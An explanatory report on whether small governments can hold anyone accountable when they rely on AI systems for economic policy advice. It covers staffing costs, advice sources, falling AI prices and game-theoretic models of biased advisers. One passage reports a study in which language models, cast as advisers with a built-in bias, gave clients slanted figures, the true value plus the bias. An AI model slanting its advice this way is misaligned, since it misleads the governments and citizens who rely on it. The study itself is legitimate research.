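# Accountability when small governments rely on AI systems for economic policy advice

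## How small governments get economic advice, and what accountability requires

Economic policy advice is the analysis a government uses when it sets taxes, borrows, negotiates trade terms or decides which ports and roads to build. Large countries produce most of it with their own staff, while countries with very small populations get much of it from international lenders, donors, consultancies and law firms. Officials in these small countries, and the consultants they hire, can now also get it from AI systems that foreign companies build and run. Accountability concerns who must explain such advice, who can question it, and who bears the consequences if it is bad.

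### What counts as a small state

The World Bank formally defines a small state as a country with fewer than 1.5 million people. According to its *Small States Update* (2025), the Bank's Small States Forum has 50 members, of which 40 are below that threshold and ten are above it but face similar difficulties. Members range in population from Tuvalu, with about 12,000 people, to Jamaica, with 2.99 million (World Bank, 2023). Lesotho, where a hospital contract drawn up with outside advisers later failed, belongs to the forum but has too many people to meet the formal definition.

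The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises nearly every country and lends to those in financial trouble, uses the same threshold but leaves out advanced economies and rich fuel exporters, which gives 34 "small developing states" (SDS). Fifteen of them have fewer than 200,000 people, and six have fewer than 100,000. *Key SDS Characteristics*, from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes economies that depend on one or two sectors, such as tourism or fishing, and that a single hurricane can set back by years. Bad advice on borrowing is expensive for such economies. Their average public debt rose from 57 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 73 per cent in 2020, and by then the IMF judged 65 per cent of them to be in debt distress or at high risk of it.

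### Why expertise costs a small state more

Much of the work of economic policy does not shrink with the population. A country of 50,000 people that wants a value-added tax needs specialists who can design it, draft the law and estimate the revenue, just as a country of 50 million does. If the work takes ten specialists at $60,000 a year each, it costs $600,000 a year in either country, or $12 per person in the small one and about one cent per person in the large one.

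Ministries are larger in countries with more people, but their staff grows much more slowly than the population. In the mid-2010s, small member states of the European Union had 3 to 15 people forecasting the economy and the public finances, compared with about 100 in large member states. They had 3 to 20 people working on tax policy, compared with 150 to 200, and 7 to 20 preparing the budget, compared with about 200. The large states' forecasting teams were therefore roughly 7 to 33 times as large, while Germany has more than 100 times as many people as Malta.

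Comparable figures for policy teams in the Pacific and the Caribbean are scarce, and total ministry headcounts can mislead because they include bookkeepers and payment clerks. Excluding tax and customs collectors, the finance ministries of Solomon Islands and Maldives each employed between 201 and 500 people in the same period, as did those of Denmark and New Zealand. In Kenya, a much larger country, only 12 per cent of finance ministry staff worked on policy, compared with about 70 per cent in the United Kingdom.

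Tuvalu is an example from the lower end. In September 2024 a team of four, two from the IMF's regional centre for the Pacific and two IMF experts, graded the government's handling of public money under an international scoring system called Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA). Five senior finance officials, two of them in acting posts, oversaw the assessment. PEFA (2025) gives top marks to the budget documents and notes that a small administration can control some spending by hand where a larger one would need software. It also describes "acute capacity constraints". The ministry's internal audit unit had not operated for some years, the government had put no purchase out to competitive tender, and the assessors received no copy of an economic analysis for any of the major investment projects. Outside partners had helped build the forecasting tools, including a spreadsheet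 model of GDP. The government does not publish the model's estimates because the data are too poor.

In *Capacity constraints and public financial management in small Pacific Island countries*, Haque, Knight and Jayasuriya (2012) tested the effect of country size with a regression on PEFA scores from 118 countries. Pacific island countries scored worse than others at the same level of income. *Small isn't always beautiful* (2013), their Devpolicy blog summary, reports that the countries' small populations accounted for the whole gap. The shortfall was greatest in specialised tasks outside the central agencies, in ministries such as health or public works, because scarce skills are concentrated in the central agencies and foreign help tends to go there too. The scores measure financial systems and provide little direct evidence about the quality of economic advice, and the World Bank's own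 slides on the work warn of a lot of "noise" in the results. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that small Pacific governments are simply badly run.

Training does not easily close the gap, because trained people leave. Carroll, Thevenot and Walker (2025), in *How to Manage Government-Sector Remuneration and Staffing in Small States*, name emigration as a complication in filling skilled government posts, even in countries where the state employs an unusually large share of workers. Raising more money is also difficult. Malifa, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *The State of SIDS Report 2026*, find that government spending and tax revenue, as shares of GDP, are already about 8 per cent higher in small island developing states (a UN grouping that includes some larger countries) than in the world as a whole. Haque and his co-authors concluded that some skills would have to keep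 coming from abroad over the long term. On that view, outside advice is a permanent part of how these governments work.

### Where outside advice comes from

The usual sources differ in how long the adviser stays and in who pays.

| Source | What the government gets | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Resident advisers | An expert who works inside a ministry, often for several years | A donor government or an international body; sometimes the host pays part |
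| Visiting missions | A small team for about two weeks, then a report | The IMF, a development bank or a donor |
| International lenders | Analysis and reform proposals that come with loans and grants | The lender or its donors; the government itself, if the advice comes out of the loan |
| Consultancies | Studies, financial models and project designs | The government, or a donor or lender on its behalf |
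| Law firms and financial advisers | Help with contracts, disputes and debt negotiations | Usually the government, by fee |

Technical assistance is expert help that a donor or international body supplies free or at a subsidy. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022), the IMF hires its experts directly and outsources none of this work. Some experts work from headquarters, some live for several years in the country or at a regional centre, and others fly in for a single mission.

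Even free advice takes up the receiving ministry's time, because officials have to assemble the data, attend meetings, read the report and decide what to do with it. This may explain an odd result in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Engagement with Small Developing States* (2022). A technical assistance project costs nearly as much in a small country as in a larger one, so a given sum buys fewer projects than it would if costs scaled with country size. Yet officials in the case-study countries did not report any unfilled demand, "given their internal constraints", which suggests they had about as much help as they could absorb. An AI system that produces a forty-page tax paper in ten minutes does not by itself increase the amount of advice officials can absorb.

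The role of outside experts is also somewhat unclear. The World Bank's *Public Financial Management in Pacific Island Countries* (2013) observes that finance ministries in the region often rely on international help to complete key tasks, though donors speak as if their role were only advisory. It distinguishes building capacity (teaching existing staff) from supplementing it (working alongside them for as long as necessary) and substituting for it (handing the task to an outsider, perhaps permanently). The presentation argues that using "capacity building" for all three "muddies accountability and incentives". If an adviser writes the revenue forecast while officially training someone else to write it, it is unclear whether the adviser is accountable for the forecast.

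### What an AI advisory system is

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Its makers train it on a large collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it can predict the next fragment of text well. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answer quality. It answers a question by generating one fragment at a time. An AI advisory system is software built around such a model, and it may also search the web, read a ministry's files or run calculations.

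Evidence about one kind of government software does not necessarily apply to another. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts what people call AI into five types. They range from systems whose rules a programmer wrote by hand, such as a benefits calculator, to general-purpose models and "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks of several steps. The advisory systems discussed here are of the latter kind, so nobody can find the reasons for an answer by reading a list of rules.

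The provider, the company that builds or runs the system, makes many decisions that the customer never sees. It chooses the training material and the standards by which the model learns to prefer one answer to another. It can add standing instructions that are hidden from the user, and it influences which sources a search tool returns. It also sets the price, the rules on keeping users' data, the countries it will serve and when it replaces one version with the next. A customer can regain some control by running an "open-weight" model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, on its own machines, but that takes equipment and staff. In *Strengthening the artificial intelligence readiness of the Caribbean* (2025), ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, could identify only one supercomputer in the Caribbean.

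A fabricated source is a reference to a report, court case or statistic that does not exist. AI models can produce these because they can generate a citation the same way they generate any other text, by imitating what one normally looks like. The result may have a real institution, a likely title and a sensible year. A related error is attributing a claim to a real document that does not contain it. Tools that look up documents reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, and an official can find either error only by checking the source.

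AI advice reaches a government by three main routes, and they leave very different trails.

An official may use a personal subscription to an AI system, which is cheap and needs no approval. But the ministry then has no contract with the provider, may not know that the system influenced a paper, and cannot easily tell what confidential data the official entered.

A government that instead buys a product made for it has a contract, and so a chance to set terms. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, gives the example of Trinidad and Tobago, whose population is close to the 1.5 million line. Participants there identified procurement as a way to ask AI vendors hard questions before a system becomes embedded, without waiting for legislation. This matters because in August 2025 ECLAC found one country in the region with a national AI strategy and none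 with a national AI law. However, this approach requires a working procurement office, and Tuvalu's record on tenders suggests that some governments would have trouble using procurement this way at all.

A consultant may also use AI on the government's behalf. The government then has a contract with the consultant, who has a contract with the AI provider, and the minister may never learn that AI drafted the recommendation unless somebody asks.

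### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relation in which an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A lost post or a damaged reputation counts as well as a legal penalty, but there must be a real possibility of some consequence. Under this definition, a ministry that publishes all its figures to an audience with no power to question it is transparent but not accountable.

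A finance minister who signs a bad loan answers to parliament and, eventually, to voters. The official who briefed the minister answers to a superior. A consultancy answers to its client under the contract, and perhaps in court. A resident adviser paid by a donor answers chiefly to the donor, and the parliament of the country that took the advice may have no power to summon the adviser. An AI provider answers to its customers under the terms they accepted, and to the regulators and courts with jurisdiction over it. The software itself cannot be an actor in Bovens's sense because, although it will generate a justification on request, it has no job, licence or money to lose.

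With so many contributors, a forum may struggle to find anyone to hold to account. Bovens discussed this as the problem of many hands. Rystrøm and colleagues apply it to AI, asking whether responsibility should lie with the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

The forum can also be the weak part. In Tuvalu, the legislature's scrutiny of audit reports, which is how a parliament learns what went wrong, received a D on all four PEFA measures. Its scrutiny of the budget received an A on three of four, even though members had less than three weeks to debate it.

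### Minister, government and public

The "client" of economic advice can mean the minister, the government or the public. The minister is a politician with a career and an election to consider. The government is a continuing institution that must repay its loans even after the minister is replaced. The public includes people who did not vote for the minister or the government, and children who will later pay taxes. Borrowing for a new stadium could help the minister but strain the government's finances and leave the public worse off, in which case an adviser who pleased the minister would have served only one of the three.

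These interests may be hard to keep apart in a small capital. Tony Hughes, commenting on the summary of the World Bank study, rejected its emphasis on skills. Hughes argued that Pacific public finances suffer mainly because politicians are so close to the work, with the prime minister, the finance minister and people around them giving formal and informal directions every day. This is one commenter's opinion, offered without data. If Hughes is right, better advice would change less than its suppliers hope. The argument also bears on capture, in which advice or policy serves the adviser, its funder or another client at the public's expense. A foreign company could capture an adviser, but so could a minister who wants a respectable-looking argument for a decision already made.

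### Three views and five questions

One view is that AI systems give small governments expertise they could never afford to employ, and should be compared with the limited, occasional advice those governments get now. A more suspicious view is that an AI adviser gives outside interests a new channel of influence, because a foreign company shapes what the system recommends and decides whether it stays available. A third view is that the source of advice matters less than a government's ability to frame a question and reject a poor answer. With these skills, a government will gain from most sources, but without them it will be vulnerable to bad advice from any source.

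Their disagreement turns on five questions:

- Whose interests shape what an AI system recommends?
- Can a government with only a few economists catch bad advice before acting on it?
- Does reliance on an adviser build local skill, or replace it?
- Who answers when the advice fails?
- Can a small state change its AI adviser, or do without one, at a cost it can bear?

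## The view that AI gives small governments expertise they could not afford

Paul Lenda, a digital adviser at a consultancy in the Pacific, argued in Pacific Advisory's *Empowering Small Governments* (May 2025) that AI could help small governments such as Vanuatu's, which serves roughly 300,000 people. Lenda said that hiring more officials is slow and expensive, and that AI systems can supply "at least rudimentary expert knowledge" where a ministry has no specialist. The article recommends Pacific Advisory for anything harder.

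International bodies make a similar case with fewer reservations. UNDP (2025) presents AI as a way for small island states to deal with "limited institutional capacity, scarce resources, and heightened vulnerability". The Caribbean Regional Technical Assistance Centre (CARTAC), through which the IMF helps 23 countries and territories, has pointed to AI's growing role in strengthening public finances, according to NBC Radio SVG's *CARTAC Underscores AI’s potential to transform public financial management in the Caribbean* (2026). Ioannis Sidiropoulos, a lawyer who studies AI and national sovereignty, makes the strongest case, calling the use of AI in public institutions a "strategic necessity" for small states in SigmaLive's *AI governance crucial for small states, technology becomes strategic infrastructure*. Sidiropoulos adds that it could also leave them too dependent on foreign technology.

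The providers describe AI as a utility. OpenAI (2026) compares it to electricity and argues that "intelligence should be available for people, businesses, and institutions to use". George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, argues in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that some countries already solve harder problems with AI "regardless of how many resources they have". The evidence is OpenAI's own usage data, in which Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the heaviest users of its agentic tools. Both countries are far larger than any small state, and heavy use does not show that the work was good.

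Most of these advocates sell AI, sell advice about it or run programmes on it, so they have a stake in the answer, but their argument does not depend on trusting them.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fixed cost of expertise, which is far higher per person in a small country. Small governments already reduce this cost by sharing experts. CARTAC's 23 members, for example, draw on a pool of experts whom few of them could employ alone. However, each expert can be in only one capital at a time, and the pool depends on donors. In September 2026, the centre's director, Matthew Byrne, spoke of significant financial pressures and thanked St Vincent and the Grenadines for easing them by hosting a workshop (Matthias, 2026, *CARTAC Chief Praises SVG Support Amid Funding Constraints*).

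With an AI system, many more users share the fixed cost of expertise. The developer pays once to train the model and spreads that cost over customers around the world, who can all use it at the same time. A small state whose ministry has four economists pays for four accounts, so it bears very little of the fixed cost.

The help is also available every day. When officials have questions after a visiting mission has left, they have to wait for an emailed reply or another visit. With an AI system, an official can work through a fifth version of a fuel tax on the evening before the cabinet meets.

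The most valuable use of AI may be checking what consultants and lenders say, which Pacific Advisory, UNDP and OpenAI do not spell out. Suppose a consultant recommends that a government borrow to expand a port that handles 100,000 tonnes of cargo a year. The consultant's study assumes that cargo will grow by 6 per cent a year, reaching about 321,000 tonnes after 20 years. An official could upload the study and ask an AI system to find that assumption, compare it with the port's past growth and redo the calculation. If cargo has grown by an average of 3 per cent a year and continues at that rate, the port would handle about 181,000 tonnes in the twentieth year, and income from cargo fees would be 44 per cent lower than forecast. The minister could then ask the lender whether the government could still repay the loan.

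Previously, a government that wanted this kind of second opinion had to hire another consultant, and many would have gone without one. The AI model's second opinion is a weaker check if the first consultant used the same model, because both may contain the same mistakes. Even so, a partial check before signing a 20-year loan could be worth more to a government than it spends on the model in a decade.

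### How fast the price is falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, over about three years. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which leaves about 8 per cent of the original cost after a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

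The rate at which prices fall varies. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on maths problems. The decline is fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two sets of maths problems. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but prices fall steeply in all of these estimates.

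A finance ministry's own bill may not fall 13-fold, because the estimate is for a fixed level of performance. A ministry that always wants the newest model may pay about the same each year for a better one. Nils Lehr, commenting on the Epoch AI article, pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. A small state that builds its budget process around a subsidised price risks having to pay more when the subsidy ends.

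### A consultant's fee and a subscription

The Commonwealth Secretariat (2024), which serves an association of 56 countries, says consultants charge between $250,000 and $1.5 million for one government policy or strategy, and that the work can take six months to a year. These figures may be high, because the Secretariat gave no source for them and published them to promote an AI tool it had developed with the chipmaker Intel. ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, costs $20 a month, according to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription*. A year's access for 20 officials would cost $4,800, or about 2 per cent of the lowest fee.

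The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because a consultant's fee can pay for much more than a written report. A good consultant visits the port, talks to the shipping agents and collects figures that nobody had written down. Advisers on a debt restructuring negotiate with the creditors. A firm also puts its name to its recommendation and can lose the client, or a lawsuit, if the work is bad. An AI subscription includes none of this. Some consultants, however, charge the fee and skip the fieldwork, and some now use AI for part of the research. Deloitte said it had done so for a small number of citations in a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, after the plan was found to contain false references.

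Checking the AI system's output also costs money. If an official on $60,000 a year spends three months testing and correcting it, that time costs $15,000, about three times as much as the 20 subscriptions. Together they come to $19,800. If the price of the subscriptions then fell 13-fold, the total would drop only to about $15,400. Most of the remaining cost would be staff time, which does not get cheaper nearly as fast. Another commenter on the Epoch AI article, who writes as Mira, also expected the cost of checking to fall much more slowly, and called it "the price of trust".

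Long, Botton and Nandakumar (2025) see a similar trade-off in *Getting to grips with AI*, a review of AI in public finance for the think tank ODI Global. They think AI could reduce staff costs and improve the quality of work, but they expect governments to need additional skilled people to oversee the systems, buy them and manage the contracts. For a small state, these specialists are a fixed cost too, which brings back part of the original problem. The total may still be well below a consultant's fee, but the saving is smaller than it would be if the subscription were the only cost.

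### What small states use AI for now

The largest AI programmes in small states are for teaching. On 16 May 2026, Malta and OpenAI announced an agreement to offer ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens. Participants who complete a University of Malta course on AI get a free one-year subscription. A state agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, manages distribution. Emerging Europe estimates that about 574,000 residents are eligible and that the subscriptions have a retail value of around $130 million, but OpenAI has not disclosed what Malta is paying. The government had set aside €100 million for digital technology and AI in its 2026 budget. It has not said who will pay for a second year of subscriptions.

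The agreement does not include a system for advising the finance ministry. It may still affect how the ministry works, since officials can take the course like anyone else. Many of them could have personal accounts before their ministries have decided what information may be entered into them.

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, and Trinidad and Tobago have both joined OpenAI's education programme, which offers AI tools and training to school systems and universities. Trinidad and Tobago also has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence, which is working with UNDP on a national AI framework and shared digital infrastructure. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Forum for Small Island Digital States* (2025) describes four online sessions aimed at Caribbean officials, which drew more than 1,200 registrants from over 20 countries. These programmes may make users of AI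 advice better informed, but they don't provide advice on tax rates or borrowing limits.

CARTAC's recent work comes closer to economic policy. From 7 to 11 September 2026, the centre, the IMF and the finance ministry of St Vincent and the Grenadines held a workshop for public finance officials and IT staff, and 19 of CARTAC's 23 members took part. According to NBC Radio SVG's *SVG hosts Regional Workshop on AI* (2026), the workshop aimed to strengthen core financial functions through better digital design and to identify where AI could change how they work. It dealt mostly with how a government prepares a budget, records payments and reports on them.

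Prime Minister Godwin Friday's opening speech, which iWitness News (2026) reported, suggests why improving administrative systems comes first. Friday said that many of the systems behind the budget are outdated and rely on manual data entry and a lot of paper. Limited capacity, which is also where advocates of AI begin their argument, left "very little room for waste, duplication, or poor decision-making". But Friday also said that AI "cannot fix a fundamentally flawed process" and is "not a substitute for human accountability". Kari Grenade, a Caribbean economist who advises on macroeconomic policy, is more hopeful about using AI to prepare budgets and apply up-to-date data to policy. However, Grenade is describing what governments could do, while the projects already in place in some Caribbean countries are things like digital tax collection and online services.

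Finance ministries in richer countries are cautious as well. OECD's *AI in public financial management* distinguishes predictive systems, which make forecasts, from prescriptive ones, which suggest what to do, and finds that ministries are prioritising prediction and the automation of routine tasks. Brazil's treasury used AI to sort local government spending into standard categories, which cut the job from 1,000 hours to eight with over 97 per cent accuracy. Sweden's financial management authority has a model that forecasts GDP and shows how much each variable contributed to the forecast. Ministries have been slow to let language models write even routine fiscal reports, possibly because of doubts about accuracy and about who would be responsible.

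A few small states may be using AI for economic forecasting. Long and colleagues list Belize, which has about 400,000 people, among the countries where such uses are emerging. They note that poorer countries appear less often in the examples, partly because advanced tools need good digital records. The IMF's guidelines on public finance software classify AI as "advanced" for that reason. The need for good records matters less for the kind of advice Lenda has in mind, because an official can question a chatbot about a consultant's report with only an internet connection and a copy of the report.

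The Commonwealth Secretariat's tool, StrategusAI, is the closest of these programmes to an AI policy adviser. The user selects from a shortlist of existing policies and adds national documents, and the software generates a draft. The Secretariat planned to pilot it in Fiji and Brunei, both small states, before offering it to all members. *The AI paradox in Commonwealth nations*, an article in the Commonwealth journal *The Round Table*, says the tool can produce a strategy in weeks instead of months and calls it an opportunity for "democratic access to policy-making". But these strategies are mainly about how a country should govern and use AI. A draft AI strategy is much easier to get roughly right than a debt plan because it can draw heavily on other countries' strategies. A weak AI strategy also does little immediate damage.

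None of these programmes or reviews documents a small state basing a major economic decision on an AI system's advice, but this is only weak evidence that none has done so. UNDP worked with eleven countries and territories and found that many of the most important choices about AI came from procurement offices, vendor contracts and civil servants acting without clear guidance. A minister could announce a tax that a chatbot had first suggested, and the public record would show only an ordinary cabinet paper.

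The case for AI advice rests on what the systems should be able to do, because they have no track record in small states that could support or undermine it. Evidence from elsewhere is also thin. The OECD reports that public studies of costs are rare and that assessments of results "remain anecdotal". Long and colleagues also report little evidence on costs and benefits, but they cite a 2024 survey of OECD countries for this, so the two reviews are probably not independent. AI has also improved a great deal since Long and colleagues published their review in April 2025.

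### Test scores and thin statistics

The benchmarks in Epoch AI's price estimate cover mathematics, hard sciences and games such as chess. These problems have clear right answers, and a chess position contains everything a player needs to know. Economic advice is harder to grade, and much of the relevant information may be missing. Models that score well on benchmarks can also fall short on real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which the group gave six models real tasks from its own work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its overall capability index. None met the standard the group sets for employees.

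An advocate could fairly answer that Epoch AI can hire a good researcher instead of using a model, but a small ministry with no trade economist has to compare the model with going without one or waiting for the next mission. For that ministry, work that falls short of a good employee's may still be a large improvement.

Thin statistics are a more serious problem, because a better model does not remove them. An island might sell 10 million litres of fuel a year and charge a duty of 40 cents a litre, which raises $4 million. Its government wants to know how much it would gain by raising the duty to 50 cents. If sales fall by 5 per cent, revenue rises to $4.75 million. If they fall by 20 per cent, revenue stays at $4 million even though fuel is more expensive.

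The answer depends on how buyers respond, and the island may have no household survey or sales records good enough to estimate that. An AI system would probably use figures from larger countries, where drivers have little choice but to pay. But on this island, a third of the fuel might go to visiting yachts that can easily fill up at the next port. Even a model that can prove theorems will miss this if nobody has written it down. Researchers have also found that models' accuracy varies by country.

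Small island states often lack such records. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0* (2026), which draws on 17 assessments of digital readiness, finds that fragmented data and weak coordination limit the benefits of digital government. An AI system may make the problem harder to notice, because it can turn a borrowed figure into a fluent report with revenue projections to the nearest thousand dollars.

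The best reply is that visiting human advisers lack the same data. An IMF economist on a two-week visit must also work without the missing survey and will often borrow the same figures from elsewhere. Outside help with Tuvalu's GDP model did not overcome the country's poor data either. If weak statistics justified rejecting AI advice, they would also justify rejecting much of the advice that small states already take.

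This reply works well against a report that a consultant wrote from another country. It is weaker against a visitor who sees the yachts in the harbour, and weaker still against an adviser who has lived on the island for three years, because people on the spot can notice facts they did not know to ask about.

Local officials can notice them too, and this is probably the best defence of the view. In a very small economy, a few phone calls to the main importers may reveal more than a survey would, and an official who knows about the yachts can tell the AI system, which then does the calculations. But this takes time from the few people who have the knowledge, and it works only if they realise that the yachts matter.

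A direct comparison would help show how much this limits AI advice, and CARTAC is well placed to run one. It could give an AI system the data that past missions had, ask it for the same revenue forecasts, and compare both sets with what the governments later collected. The forecasts would need to cover years after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model might already have the results.

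## The view that an AI adviser is a new channel for outside interests

An AI system could do well in a forecasting test like the one CARTAC might run and still give slanted advice. Officials can check a revenue forecast against what the government later collects, but nobody can observe how the country would have fared with a smaller port or a higher tax on foreign software companies.

People who are suspicious of AI advisers argue that advice tends to favour whoever pays for or controls the adviser, and that a client who can't check the advice will follow it anyway. Foreign advisers with other clients have long worked in small capitals, so on this view AI mainly changes the scale of outside influence. A company that wanted to influence 30 finance ministries through people would have to place or win over 30 advisers, but if all 30 ministries use the same AI system, one change to its training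 or hidden instructions reaches them all.

### Why a government might follow a biased adviser

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a client can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants something different. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, a draft paper supported by Britain's financial regulator, applied a simple version of their theory to compare ways of using such an adviser.

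Suppose a government has to decide how much to spend on a port, from nothing to $100 million. The theory represents this range as 0 to 1. Every amount in the range is equally likely to be the best one, and only the adviser knows which it is. The adviser wants the government to spend a fixed amount, b, more than that, perhaps because a construction firm is also its client. If b = 0.05, the adviser always wants the government to spend $5 million too much. The government's loss is the square of its error, so missing by $20 million is four times as bad as missing by $10 million.

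A government with no advice does best to choose the middle, $50 million, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A government that does whatever the adviser wants is always wrong by b, so its loss is b squared, which is 0.0025 at b = 0.05 and 0.0625 at b = 0.25. Following the adviser is better than deciding uninformed until b reaches about 0.29, so an uninformed government is better off with an adviser who always overspends by $28 million than with no adviser.

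The government could instead listen to the adviser and then make up its own mind, but the adviser will anticipate this. Suppose the best amount is $40 million and the adviser wants $45 million. A government that knows about the bias will subtract $5 million from whatever it hears, so the adviser has a reason to say $50 million, and the government then has a reason to subtract $10 million. The government therefore cannot trust any exact figure.

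Rough statements can still be credible. At b = 0.05, the adviser can honestly report whether the best amount is below about $13 million, between $13 million and $47 million, or higher, and the government then spends the amount in the middle of that range. Suppose the adviser knows that the best amount is $10 million and wants the government to spend $15 million. If it reports the true range, the government spends about $7 million. If it claims the next range up, the government spends $30 million, which is further from what the adviser wants. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, so a larger bias allows fewer ranges. At b = 0.25 a single range covers the whole scale, and the adviser's reports give the government no useful information.

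Ottaviani's formulas give these average losses:

| Bias (b) | Excess the adviser wants | Follow the adviser | Listen, then decide | Decide uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $5 million | 0.0025 | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | $10 million | 0.0100 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | $20 million | 0.0400 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | $25 million | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | $30 million | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

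Whenever the adviser's reports carry any information, the client does better to follow the adviser than to listen and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that well beyond the port example, a client does better to hand the decision to a better-informed adviser as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the client's own uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the client worse off unless the conflict is extreme, so a minister's power to refuse may protect the government less than it seems.

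### What this implies about dependency

In this theory, a government can know that its adviser is biased and lose something on every decision, yet still be right to follow the adviser's advice. The minister keeps the formal right to decide, but the adviser has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, and always gets exactly the amount it wanted. This can happen without lies or bribes. The bias could come from a sponsor or from a sincere belief that ports are good for islands.

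The amount of bias a government should tolerate depends on how badly it would do alone. If the ministry's own staff could narrow the best amount to a range of $50 million, the loss from deciding alone would be about 0.021 instead of 0.083, and following the adviser would stop being worthwhile once its bias, b, reached 0.14. An adviser that can choose its slant, or sell it to a sponsor, can therefore go about twice as far with a government that lacks this expertise before the government would do better alone.

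Ottaviani, drawing on earlier work by the economist Bengt Holmström, shows that a client does better to follow the adviser only up to a ceiling of 1 − b. At b = 0.25, this ceiling would limit the government's spending on the port to $75 million and cut its average loss by a third, to 0.042. But to set the ceiling correctly, the government has to know which way the adviser leans and by how much.

Ottaviani also explains why an outsider might pay to bias an adviser. If every client understood the adviser's interests, the outsider would gain nothing on average, because clients would discount the advice. The outsider can gain if some clients take recommendations at face value and the adviser cannot tell which ones. When half the clients are naive, the adviser adds 2b to the true figure, compared with b when all of them are. At b = 0.05, each naive client then loses 0.01, four times as much as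 if all were naive, while the sophisticated clients work out the truth and lose nothing. AI providers serve treasuries with hundreds of economists as well as ministries with four, so a small state could be in the position of the naive client. However, nobody has shown that a provider inflates its advice for this reason.

So far the adviser has always known the facts. In another version, it knows the best amount only some of the time. Otherwise its figure is worthless, and it cannot tell which kind it has. If the figure is right half the time and the adviser properly allows for its uncertainty, the government should follow its advice only if b is below about 0.14. If the adviser always recommends its figure with full confidence, following it is no better than guessing, even if it has no bias. An AI system that presents another country's figures as local could be this kind of adviser.

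### What the theory leaves out

*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) surveys later work, most of which is more encouraging for the client. An adviser who expects to be consulted again has a reason to build a reputation for honesty, provided the client can find out afterwards whether the advice was true. A client also gains from consulting two advisers with opposite biases, and can learn more if it has some information of its own. A small state may find each of these hard to arrange. It may not know for 20 years whether a new port was too big, and two AI systems are unlikely to have opposite biases if the companies behind them want the same things.

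Advice can also be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller who profits equally from either of two goods. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which one is better, and both gain. Similarly, a lender that would earn the same from financing a port or a road could give reliable advice on which project is better, but unreliable advice on whether the government should borrow.

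Deimen and Szalay (2017) also provide an argument against simply following an adviser's recommendations. In their model, the adviser chooses what to investigate. An adviser who will make the decision investigates only what it wants to know. If the client keeps the decision and will discount self-serving advice, the adviser may have a reason to study matters equally useful to both of them, and in those cases the client does better by listening to the adviser than by handing over the decision. A ministry that visibly accepts whatever its consultants propose gives them no reason to study what is useful to both sides.

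Language models do not seem to play the game as the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the adviser's position, gave each one the true value, a bias and the scoring rule, and had it write a short message to the client. The theory predicts vague messages, but the models mostly gave the true value plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the figures were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructing the models to maximise their own score made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, but the models revealed nearly everything.

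This kind of exaggeration is harmless to a client who can subtract it. The client in the experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned from logged messages and the true values behind them, and the researchers collected 200 messages for each combination of model, bias and instructions. A finance ministry that restructures its debt once a decade has no such record. If the ministry took the figure at face value, its loss would be b squared. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness would not have helped an adviser facing this client, so the results do not show what the models would do where it does help. The four more advanced models could often produce the vague messages when told how many ranges to use.

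### Kemmerer and the lenders

The best-known foreign economic adviser of the 1920s was Edwin Walter Kemmerer, a professor at Princeton. *Money Doctors and Latin American Central Banks* lists reforms made on his advice in Colombia (1923), Chile (1925), Ecuador (1926), Bolivia (1927) and Peru (1931), none of which is a small state. The reforms included new central banks and a return to the gold standard, under which a government promises to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. Governments hoped the reforms would attract foreign capital, and at first they did. Currencies stabilised and governments sold bonds in New York and London.

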